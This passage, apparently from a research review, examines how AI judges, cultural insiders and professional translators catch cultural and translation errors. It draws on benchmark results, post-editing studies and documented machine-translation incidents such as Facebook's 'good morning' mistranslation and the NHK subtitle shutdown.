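| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Even the best judge missed more than 40% of the errors. The recall figures may be too high, because earlier models from Google and OpenAI had helped find many of the errors in the benchmark. When the researchers counted only the errors that people had found, no judge recovered more than 48%. Precision is probably understated, because the benchmark does not contain every real error.

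Among the six best judges, recall depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Recall, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error (thin) | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy (thin) | 0.38–0.69 |
| Cultural connotation error (thick) | 0.25–0.55 |
| Cultural specificity error (thick) | 0.28–0.47 |
| Cultural missingness (thick) | 0.19–0.31 |

The scoring may explain part of the low recall for missing context. Annotators had to attach each gap to some nearby words, and a judge that noticed the same gap might have chosen different ones. But scoring cannot explain all of it, because recall for missing context was still the lowest, at 0.10 to 0.31, in another test where the judges only had to say whether a given sentence contained an error. Most sentences in that test had no errors, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly even though it caught only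 24% of the faulty ones.

The judges' F1 was lowest on American texts and highest on Bengali ones. The Bengali texts had more ordinary language mistakes, which are easier to find, so the gap doesn't mean that the judges understand Bangladesh better than the United States. Models adapted for Korean or Southeast Asian languages did not beat the best general models in those languages.

### Looking things up, and telling the judge what to look for

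The researchers also tried to replace judgment with fact-checking. A program extracted every cultural claim in a text and searched for support in Wikipedia or through Google Search. F1 was only 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google, lower than for any of the ten judges. Wikipedia has little information about everyday life, so the program flagged many ordinary details that it could not confirm. With Google, the program confirmed claims that were true in general but wrong in their setting.

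One description of funeral customs used *han*, a Korean word for a shared sense of grief and sorrow. The program approved the sentence because a search confirmed the definition, but Korean readers objected because *han* is a much broader historical feeling than mourning for the dead. An outsider who checked the sentence with a search engine would probably have approved it too.

Adding definitions and examples of each error category to the judge's prompt helped more. Gemma's recall rose from 34% to 39%, with a larger gain for thick errors than for thin ones, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 hardly changed (from 0.43 to 0.44). Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of thick cultural errors rose by 12 percentage points, although this comes from a single run and its overall F1 dropped slightly.

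Examples can also narrow the range of errors a judge finds. Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories when all its example errors were thin. A longer list with more false alarms may be useful to an insider, who can quickly dismiss bad suggestions, but it is much less useful to an editor who knows neither the language nor the country and has to act on every item.

### Newer judges do well when an insider has told them what matters

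All of these models now have successors, but nobody seems to have published the successors' scores on this benchmark. The closest recent evidence concerns translation. In November 2026, Zamaraeva and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge of English subtitles for the five Soviet comedies. For each film, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had each produced translations under six conditions, ranging from no help to approved translations of the famous lines. The researchers compared the judge's ranking of the conditions with that of a human expert, who had rated only the famous lines.

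When Sonnet read whole films and listed the errors, its rankings matched the expert's no better than chance, with average correlations of −0.21 and −0.32 for the two translators. When it saw only the famous lines, each with an approved explanation of why it mattered and an approved translation, the averages rose to 0.80 and 0.73. Part of this improvement came from recognizing the approved translations. Without that condition, the averages were 0.67 and 0.52, still well above chance.

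The comparison is slightly uneven, because the judge that reviewed the whole film also had to consider thousands of ordinary lines that the expert had not rated. The English versions also had only one expert, and she had approved the explanations herself. But an older judge's complaints show that attention was not the only problem. In one film, Ivan the Terrible dismisses a modern woman with "Leave me, old woman, I am in sorrow". GPT-5.4 called this approved translation too literal to be funny, although the humor comes from its stiff, mock-royal tone.

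In *Carnival Night*, a drunk lecturer starts counting stars and declares that five are best, which Soviet viewers would connect with the label on a cognac bottle. Even with the explanations, Sonnet seldom flagged translations that lost this allusion.

Models are getting better at finding such lines. GPT-5.2 searched the web and found 29 of the 71 famous lines, while Opus 5.5 found 58. By Sonnet's grading, Opus 5.5 correctly explained 47 lines and GPT-5.2 explained 17. Even Opus 5.5 therefore left about a third of the lines without a sound explanation, although they are famous enough for people to discuss them online. The web has less information about what a particular tea stall or form of address suggests to local readers. Each annotator took less than a day per film to prepare the explanations and translations.

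In other studies, AI judges also did well when the task was narrow and the norm was already written down. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time on whether an answer matched a documented norm. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter than the person. In *ScopeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 sorted 200 examples about cultural norms into three categories. Its agreement with the final human labels was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, not far below the 0.78 between the two human annotators.

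AI judges did worse when they had to supply the cultural knowledge themselves. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with an expert linguist who is a native speaker of Igbo, a language of southern Nigeria. Both scored 1,238 answers to questions such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five pieces. They agreed closely on the quality of the language (a weighted kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all on whether the answers were true to the culture (below 0.12), where the AI judge was too generous. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old. There was also only one linguist, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's own standards.

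Ochieng and colleagues found that the same AI judges were more reliable for some communities' stories than for others. They asked five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, to score the illustrated stories about diabetes from 0 to 100. The judges' scores correlated strongly with those of community members for Luo stories (0.82 to 0.89) and less strongly for Hausa stories (0.67 to 0.80). For AmaXhosa stories from South Africa, no judge's scores correlated reliably with the community's after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. For Xichangana stories from Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the community's.

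An error of that size would let bad stories through a simple quality check. If a health charity published every story that the AI judge scored at 60 or more, a Xichangana story that local people scored at 30 would pass. The charity could not have detected this problem from good results for the Luo stories. It would need a sample of human scores from each community before relying on the judge there.

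### A judge trained on cultural errors

Another approach is to train a model specifically for the job, and the metric *ExCAM* is an example. Its developers took questions, answers and short texts from nine existing datasets, covering everyday customs, etiquette, exam questions, opinion surveys and irony. They made faulty versions by choosing a wrong answer or asking a language model to insert a mistake. Then they trained two open models to report the location, type and severity of each error and explain it. In one sample report, the error is a claim that no Germans like schnitzel.

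The better version was about 80% accurate at detecting whether a text contained an error, up from about 66% before training. It also beat GPT-5 on six of the nine datasets in a smaller comparison. GPT-5 is now old, so a current model might close the gap without special training.

Half of the texts in the test contained errors, which makes the result look better than it would in everyday use. On the errors made from wrong answers, the metric flagged 72% of the faulty texts and passed 87% of the sound ones. If only 10 texts in 100 were faulty, it would flag about 7 of them and about 12 sound ones. An insider would then check about 19 texts instead of 100, and about 3 faulty ones would go out unchecked.

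The training data also favours errors that are easy to verify. Four annotators checked 100 of the inserted errors, using online sources for unfamiliar cultures. For 94% of the 80 English samples, all three people who judged the sample agreed that it contained a real error, at least in part. This suggests the data is of good quality, but if people with no knowledge of a culture can confirm nearly all of its errors by searching, most of those errors are probably thin. A metric trained on them may catch errors like the schnitzel example and still miss errors like the jasmine one.

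The 80% can't be compared with the F1 of 0.51 in *JuICE*. The trained metric mostly judged short items with a known answer, while the other judges had to find the exact words that native speakers objected to in a long text.

### Which insiders?

All of these scores treat the judgments of a few insiders as the correct answers. Yet one American rejected more than a third of the errors that another American had marked, and the benchmark left those errors out. Leaving them out filters personal quirks, but also anything that only one of the two readers could see. For example, a Christian reader in Indonesia might object to a story in which everyone at a school observes Ramadan. If a Muslim colleague found the scene ordinary, the benchmark would omit the objection.

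The annotators were also not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited mainly through universities and the online platform Prolific, and required good English. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, nine were women, and none was over 34, though the texts touched on subjects such as *hwangap*, the sixtieth birthday. Thirteen of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Only the American group included anyone aged 45 or over. In a country where fluent English usually comes with a long education, the language requirement also selects by class. Such a group may miss the same errors about old age, manual work or village life.

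The rule requires annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the country, no matter when they lived there. It would admit a 58-year-old who left Dhaka at 30 but exclude a 30-year-old who has lived there since the age of 16. The older person may know how people addressed their elders in the 1990s, while the younger one knows how they do it now. Either could be the right reviewer, depending on who will read the text.

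Region matters within a country too. According to the explanation for the jasmine error, the association with spirits is especially Javanese, and the story's vocabulary implies a Javanese setting. An Indonesian from another island might approve the sentence. Uzor and colleagues included two Igbo-speaking states, Imo and Ebonyi, because Imo is the reference point for the standard language and Ebonyi has a dialect that rarely appears online. But their multiple-choice questions had the same correct answer for both states, so a high score could not show that a model knew the difference between the two.

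Reviewers from the culture sometimes object to a detail only because it is uncommon. Korean annotators marked "soda" in a story set in a Seoul sports bar, since fans there overwhelmingly drink beer with their fried chicken during a big match. A Korean who doesn't drink alcohol might see nothing wrong. As with the simple cooking pots, the detail matters more if it recurs in many texts.

*ExCAM* has this problem in its training data. In one example, a model has to answer a survey question as a typical person from Malaysia. The metric treats "Not well at all" as a cultural error because the most common answer among Malaysians was "Not too well". That is fair if the text claims to report what most Malaysians think, but it would wrongly count a minority opinion as a mistake if a single Malaysian character expressed it. The developers acknowledge that the metric may overvalue majority views.

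Disagreement among insiders also affects how good an AI judge appears to be. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, whether AI systems in short dialogues showed behaviours such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. These people were judging conduct rather than cultural errors in a text. All four AI judges agreed most with the majority in countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. Low agreement between an AI judge and the majority elsewhere may therefore mean that the model misunderstands the country or that people there are divided.

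An AI judge's high score can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that combining the labels of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass human raters. The texts in that study described software, but the same problem could easily arise with culture. Suppose three insiders accept a story and two reject it. The combined label is "accept", so a judge that always follows the majority gets a perfect score, and the two who objected count as wrong. If those two are the group's only members of a religious minority, the score hides the objections that mattered most.

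Discussion preserves more of this information than a vote. After community members had annotated the diabetes stories on their own, Ochieng and colleagues brought them together to discuss the stories they had agreed on, then the ones they had not. People could revisit details they might have missed and keep or change their original view. A publisher with a small budget could do the same with two or three readers and record who objected and why. For a leaflet aimed at elderly Korean patients, one objection from a 75-year-old should count for more than the approval of two students.

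## Do professional translators catch more, and does editing an AI draft make them miss more?

An organization that wants a more expert review than two students can give will often hire a professional translator. Increasingly, the translator's job is post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Training might help her catch errors, but working from a draft might make her miss some that she would never have made herself. Studies seldom separate these two effects, and most of them look at errors of meaning and terminology. The best evidence about culture comes from people who wrote with AI suggestions, not from translators.

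### Telling a human translation from a machine's

In 2018, a group of researchers reported that their Chinese–English system translated news as well as professionals did. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and they scored one sentence at a time. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested the claim again with the same translations. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked three English versions of 299 sentences. A statistical method turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better:

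| Translation | Professionals' score | Researchers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| The 2018 system | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate, 2017 | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both the professionals and the researchers could tell that Google's version was the worst, but only the professionals reliably preferred the human translation to the 2018 system. The professionals also agreed with each other slightly more than the researchers did (a kappa of 0.25, compared with 0.13).

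With five raters, though, it is hard to be sure that training made the difference. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker.

Other comparisons also suggest that professionals catch more errors. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. The explanation given was that people without training miss subtle differences and tend to accept a sentence when it is hard to fix. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a large 2021 study in which experts who saw the context ranked translation systems quite differently from crowd workers. Research from 2009 found that crowd workers' combined scores were very similar to those of machine translation developers, but systems then made cruder mistakes. Training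 probably matters more now that the remaining errors are harder to see.

Professionals also need the whole text. In a second experiment, Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators which version kept the meaning better. When they saw isolated sentences, they chose the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, which is not a reliable difference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. In one article, the system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader has to see both sentences to notice the problem, as with the Great Wall's changing name in the Portuguese texts.

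The professional translations also contained many errors. A bilingual member of the research team checked 150 sentences and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's translations and 81 of the professional translator's. A second professional version, which an agency had revised heavily to make the English more fluent, had errors in 103. Part of the meaning was missing from 62 of its sentences, compared with 22 in the first human version and 34 in the machine's. Läubli and colleagues attribute the omissions to this revision, which apparently removed content to improve fluency.

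### When the subject matters more than the training

A trained translator can still lack the knowledge that a particular text requires. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts. One group consisted of 16 researchers in natural language processing, the field the abstracts came from. The other had four people from the translation world, including students and teachers. The comparison below covers the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, with percentages calculated from the study's counts:

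| What happened | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed a machine error but left it wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Left a machine error untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Introduced an error into a correct passage | 33 | 26 |

The translators left almost twice as many machine errors untouched as the researchers did. Technical terms were part of the problem. The translators' versions still had 2.6 terminology errors per text, compared with 1.6 in the researchers'. The translators may also have been following a professional habit of changing only what is necessary.

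The comparison favoured the researchers because the study encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, so they knew what each sentence was supposed to say. All the most serious errors in the edited texts came from a single edit by one translator, so a different four people might have produced a smaller gap. However, a larger share of the researchers' remaining errors than of the translators' concerned meaning, including omissions.

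These were errors of meaning and terminology in scientific French. Still, a cultural insider reviewing a story about her own town is somewhat like a scientist editing her own abstract. Even without having studied translation, she would probably find problems that a translator from elsewhere would miss. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for cultural errors.

### What volunteers and professionals changed

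*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger comparison, but a less informative one than it appears from its numbers. MMLU is a widely used English-language test for AI models, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers used Google Translate to translate MMLU into 41 languages and asked people to correct the results. Paid professionals worked on Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers who spoke the languages worked on 11 others.

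The professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, or 38.5% of the set, while the volunteers edited 362, or 17.7%. Singh and colleagues think the difference reflects time and resources rather than how many problems each group noticed. The volunteers contributed whatever hours they could, and people fully reviewed only about 37% of the questions available for checking. An unedited question may therefore have been good, or nobody may have read it. A company that measures its reviewers by counting corrections has the same problem unless it also records which passages they read.

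In a separate step, the project's 200 professional and volunteer annotators judged whether answering each of 2,850 English questions took knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. At least three people judged each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. They labelled 28% of the questions as culturally sensitive. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture. One question is about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, and another is about voting behaviour in the United States.

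The annotators judged the English originals, so their labels identify the knowledge a question requires rather than errors in its translation. Correcting the translation doesn't remove that requirement. An editor can turn the question about American voters into perfect Hindi, and it will still test students in Delhi on American voters. A reviewer can catch this only if her instructions allow her to say that the question itself is unsuitable, which was not part of the translation task.

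### How a draft influences its editor

Two tendencies could make an editor miss errors that she would have avoided in her own translation. The first is anchoring, which means staying close to a starting point supplied by someone else. Instead of deciding how to express an idea, an editor only has to decide whether the existing sentence is acceptable, and many sentences that she would never have written are acceptable. Someone translating the notice about rubber duckies from scratch would have to choose a Spanish image, but an editor who sees *patito de hule* already has a correct translation and little reason to reconsider it.

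The second is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. An anchored editor may read a sentence carefully and leave it alone, while one with automation bias may not really check it. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) describes how people can get used to confirming what the software suggests after many examples without a problem, especially if mistakes have no immediate consequences. The study asked people to check translation errors that software had marked, and concluded that they had not developed this bias during the work. This is somewhat reassuring, but the task was much shorter than the years a professional may spend post-editing.

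In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly professionals edit machine translations. They planted 13 serious errors in translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. Six translators edited the text without highlights, while another 18 saw words that might be wrong highlighted by one of three methods.

| Planted error | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with highlights (range across methods) |
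|---|---|---|
| The title *The Last of Us* translated word for word | 83% | 100% |
| A verb turned into its opposite | 67% | 67–83% |
| "No" removed from "no significant differences" | 50% | 33–50% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Professionals with the source text beside them fixed fewer than half of the serious errors. All six who worked without highlights missed the same three wrong acronyms in one document.

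Of these errors, the one in the title of *The Last of Us*, a video game and television series, is the closest to a cultural error, and nearly everyone fixed it. It is a weak example, though, because a quick search would show how Italians refer to the series. The editing screen also lacked the glossaries and spell-checkers that translators normally use, so they may have missed more than usual.

The highlights helped, though most translators said the highlights had not influenced their editing or revealed errors they would otherwise have missed. In Italian, translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while in Dutch they changed about a third less. With only three people for each method and language, individual habits could explain part of this, but translators' impressions seem a poor guide to what affects them. The same caution applies to the native speakers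 in *JuICE* who accepted most of the errors AI models had marked.

Neither this experiment nor the one with research abstracts had a group that translated the same texts from scratch, so they measure the errors editors leave in but not how many of those errors are due to the draft. People who translate from scratch also make mistakes, such as the 81 faulty sentences in the professional news translation.

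One result does suggest that drafts have a lasting influence. In the French study, the translators' final versions tended to be worse when the machine's draft was worse. This was less true of the researchers, who produced good versions even from the weakest system's drafts, perhaps because they could also rely on their knowledge of the subject.

### Editing usually improves the text

Editors leave some errors in place but remove many others. Sarti and colleagues had other translators examine a sample of 148 passages. Editing without highlights reduced the average number of major errors from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. Minder and colleagues scored the raw French translations at 62 out of 100, compared with 78 after the translators had edited them and 87 after the researchers had.

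*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) also found that post-editing by either a person or a language model reduced the number of errors, and suggests combining the two. Sarti and colleagues cite earlier research in which post-editing made translators more productive without lowering quality in several kinds of text.

Suppose a machine draft contains 20 errors and an editor fixes 11 of them, about the rate for the translators in the French study. If she would have made 15 errors translating from scratch, the edited draft, with nine errors left, is better and probably took less time. These figures are invented, but they show how post-editing can produce a better text than translating from scratch even when editors miss many of the machine's errors.

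This argument is weaker when the errors are cultural. A clinic that uses one model for all its leaflets may get the same overfamiliar form of address in every one, and an editor who finds it acceptable will leave it in all of them. Several translators working from scratch would at least make different choices. The study by Sarti and colleagues has a small category for register errors, which includes such problems. After editing without highlights, minor register errors fell from eight to three in Italian and rose from two to three in Dutch. Those numbers are too small to show whether editors are good at finding register errors.

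The drafts in these studies came from dedicated translation programs, not the large language models that lead the field in late 2026. Much of the improvement from editing came from fixing obvious mistakes. Current models would make fewer of these, so editing their drafts would probably improve them less.

### Literary translation

The concern about anchoring is strongest in literature, where a correct sentence can still disappoint. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which six professionals translated literary text from English into Catalan. They worked faster when editing neural machine translations, but preferred to translate from scratch because they felt less constrained. In a series of articles cited by Ferstler and colleagues, Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral have studied how machine translation affects creativity. They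 call it "a constraint for literary texts" in the title of one article.

The 2018 systems and the translators' feelings about them may be out of date. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) also comes from that period of weaker systems. In it, three professional translators preferred published human translations to machine versions 84% of the time and complained that many of Google Translate's paragraphs were too literal.

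AI translations are still sometimes literal. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed close to the original when they translated cultural references in film subtitles, while human subtitlers more often replaced, generalized or omitted them. An editor who starts from the model's version would have to abandon a correct translation to do the same. How often editors do this probably varies a lot. In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), some translators who edited ChatGPT's version of literary prose changed little or nothing. The study interprets this as a sign of trust, but the translation may also have been good.

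The translation of the wolf's couplet in the Soviet comedy may be an example of anchoring. A language model drafted candidates for the approved translations, and a human expert accepted, revised or rejected them. The approved line, "I'm the Big Bad Wolf, and I know a piglet or two!", is funny but doesn't rhyme. When given an explanation of the line, Claude Opus 5.5 rhymed "gruff" with "I know my stuff". The expert may have stayed too close to the earlier drafts, or may have liked the pun on "a thing or two". Zamaraeva and colleagues remark that a rhyme with the right mock menace is hard to find and that a professional would be glad to receive such a candidate, so a good draft can also give an editor more options.

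### Do insiders correct a culturally poor draft?

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) comes closest to testing whether people correct cultural problems without being asked. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their own country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others could accept or ignore suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

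The model's first suggestions suited Americans better than Indians. It first suggested pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested. People who had something else in mind kept typing, and the suggestions often adapted once the text gave an Indian context.

| Result | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
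| Indians who wrote about Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who wrote about an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (on a scale from −1 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts that a program correctly identified as Indian or American | 91% | 84% |
| The same for emails only | 83% | 60% |

Indian writers hardly changed their choice of festival. The difference in their choice of public figure was larger, but the groups were too small to show that the suggestions caused it. Writing style changed more clearly. In the emails, which had no foods or festivals to reveal the writer's country, the program became much worse at telling writers from the two countries apart.

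The suggestions moved Indians' texts toward Americans' unaided writing more than they moved Americans' texts toward Indians' unaided writing, although both effects were small. Better grammar does not seem to explain the difference, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indians' texts.

The descriptions of Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show more clearly what disappeared. One participant who wrote without AI suggestions described praying to the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. One who used suggestions mentioned lamps and fireworks, but much of the rest was about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. In the texts about biryani, a rice dish, one participant writing without AI described the Malabar style, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who used AI, praised the dish's "rich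 flavors and spices".

The second version of each text leaves out context, a problem *JuICE* calls cultural missingness, but contains nothing false. Indian writers readily rejected a suggestion that they loved Christmas, but accepted phrases that could describe almost any holiday. If editors behave similarly, an insider will correct the wrong festival in a draft but may leave a generic description of the right one.

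Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans, and treat the difference as significant. But their test compared repeated samples from the same 260 texts, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. A gap of four percentage points could easily be chance in a study of this size, so it is weak evidence that the Indian writers made an extra effort to correct the model.

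It is unclear whether the writers noticed the problem, as with the Japanese and American employees who kept parts of AI email drafts. Participants received $2 for writing four texts of at least 50 words each and completing a survey, and nobody asked them to represent India. They might have recognized a phrase as bland but accepted it to finish sooner. A reviewer told to look for missing detail would probably do better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might suggest Diwali first to a user in India, but it could still describe the festival in general terms.

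### Time and pay

Läubli and colleagues list limited time, attention and motivation among the reasons professional translations contain errors. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which experts who put special effort into their translations produced markedly better ones than professionals working under normal conditions. An organization that judges human review by hurried work may therefore underestimate what its reviewers could do.

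Some translators surveyed by Sarti and colleagues linked these conditions to culture. One wrote that greater productivity came "at the cost of idioms and cultural factors". Another said that post-editing left translators less in touch with the text and was "often poorly paid". These are individual opinions, and the same study found no clear relationship between a translator's speed and how much the text improved.

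Deadlines could still do harm despite that result, because the faster translators were working at their own pace. Someone who naturally works quickly is in a different position from someone who has to hurry because the rate per word is low. No experiment appears to have varied pay or deadlines and counted the cultural errors that reviewers missed.

An organization that can pay for only a little of a translator's time could ask for her own wording of a line before she sees the machine's. For example, it could give a Mexican translator the sentence about pollution and rubber duckies, ask how she would put it to viewers in Mexico, and only then show her the machine's version. She would need to do this only for the few lines that depend on culture, and could edit the rest as usual.

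## What has happened when no qualified person checked the output?

The translators and annotators in these experiments had at least been asked to look for problems. Outside experiments, organizations often publish or act on a machine translation before anyone who reads both languages has seen it. News outlets and the organizations themselves have documented some of the resulting failures. The six cases here date from 2017 to 2026, and five involve errors of meaning. In the sixth, the wording was normal in the target language but took a political side that the publisher rejects. None is clearly a cultural error, probably more because such errors rarely make the news than because they rarely happen.

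### A greeting that became a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement.

*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reported that a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest. The newspaper Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, but the police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). In a statement quoted in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’*, Facebook admitted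 that its translation systems had made an error.

Any Arabic speaker could have seen that the translation was wrong, according to Arabic speakers whom Haaretz consulted and Gizmodo quoted. A colleague who read Arabic could therefore have prevented the arrest in a few seconds. Instead, the officers realized their mistake while interrogating the man and released him after a few hours.

The officers could not compare the Hebrew with the Arabic, but they could compare it with the photograph. The smiling man with a coffee might have made them doubt the translation, but attackers had used bulldozers before, so the officers took the picture as further evidence of a threat. Their existing beliefs made the error more convincing, as with the outsiders who accept a stereotyped picture because it matches what they expect.

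Screening large numbers of posts makes such mistakes more likely. The Forward reports that Israeli security frequently monitors Palestinians' social media accounts for threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police screen 100,000 posts, of which 10 are real threats. The software translates all 10 correctly, but turns one harmless post in 1,000 into a threat. The police then see about 110 threatening translations, of which only 10 (9%) are real threats, even though the software rarely makes this mistake. An officer who reads Arabic would need to check only those 110 or so posts to find the false alarms.

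### "Not necessary" in Virginia

In 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's English FAQ page about COVID-19 vaccines said that the vaccine was not required. Google Translate rendered this in Spanish as "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". The department at first defended the wording. WAVY's *Translation on Virginia Department of Health's website told Spanish readers* quotes the department's communications director as saying that many Spanish speakers "do read this form as it was intended", meaning that nobody would force them to have the vaccine.

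The defence has some merit, because "not *necesaria*" can mean "optional", and anyone who has just read the English will probably take it that way. But someone who reads only the Spanish could conclude that she doesn't need the vaccine. At the time, health experts strongly recommended it, and Latinos in Virginia were catching the virus at alarming rates. This is an error of meaning, but a dictionary would not settle the argument. A bilingual reviewer who compared the two sentences might have approved the translation. To see the problem, she would have had to imagine someone using the page to decide whether to get vaccinated.

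The Virginia Department of Health does not seem to have had a qualified reviewer for its Spanish vaccine page. MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* describes a newspaper investigation which found that the department's critical vaccine information was translated mainly by Google Translate and three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. Google had cautioned medical providers against using the free tool for medical translations. The department's *Language Translation Disclaimer* states that it does not guarantee the accuracy of Google's translations. That leaves readers to check the translations, and many of them need the Spanish version because they can't read the English one.

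According to the American Translators Association, students at George Mason University noticed the error first. They told Dr. Rebecca Vargas-Jackson, their teacher and a member of the state's vaccine advisory group, and the group raised it at a meeting. The wording had been on the page for nearly a month when the department corrected it, Graham reported in *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*.

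Correcting the sentence did not change how the Virginia Department of Health produced its translations. The following month, a newspaper reporter whose first language is Spanish pointed out that the state's new vaccine registration site also used Google Translate, according to Graham's *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*. Four years later, the department had a translation manager, a library of translated documents and a price list for outside translators, according to its *Language Access Resource Guide* (2025). The error on the vaccine page may have contributed to these changes, but they could have had other causes.

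### A normal Chinese name that NHK could not use

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used Google's AI to subtitle the live stream of its English-language television channel. On February 10, 2025, the channel reported on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States and mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Some of the Chinese subtitles used the islands' Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands.

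An NHK employee noticed that subtitles had called the Senkaku Islands the Diaoyu Islands, according to a Japan News report in the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). NHK shut down the whole subtitle service the same day, after about five years of operation. Its president said that the translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

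The report gives nine subtitle languages, while a Jiji Press story in the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) gives ten. Both may be right, because the list in *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022), from ABU, an association of Asian and Pacific broadcasters, has nine languages if Chinese counts once and ten if its simplified and traditional scripts count separately.

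Nobody could have checked the subtitles in advance, because the software translated the English captions and displayed the results in real time. A reviewer from China might not have objected, since Diaoyu is the usual name for the islands there. Only someone who knew what NHK is supposed to call them would have noticed the error. NHK's standards for international broadcasts reflect the official views of the Japanese government, according to The Star's *NHK director resigns over Chinese staffer's comment* (2024). To catch political errors, then, a reviewer may need to know the publisher's policies better than the readers' culture.

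NHK's staff had reason to be alert because, in August 2024, a Chinese contractor who worked on its Chinese-language radio news said on air that the islands were part of China. *NHK’s Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that a director resigned and that the government formally warned NHK for breaking its own program standards. The incident involved no translation software and was not caused by poor Chinese. An organization that hires a fluent reviewer still has to tell her which names and positions it requires and be able to rely on her to use them.

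### Posts whose authors could not control the translation

On July 15, 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada, the state's main language, to mourn the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". The translation misidentified who had died, according to Orie's CNN report, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. Siddaramaiah complained publicly. Two days after the post, Meta apologized and said it had fixed the problem, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025).

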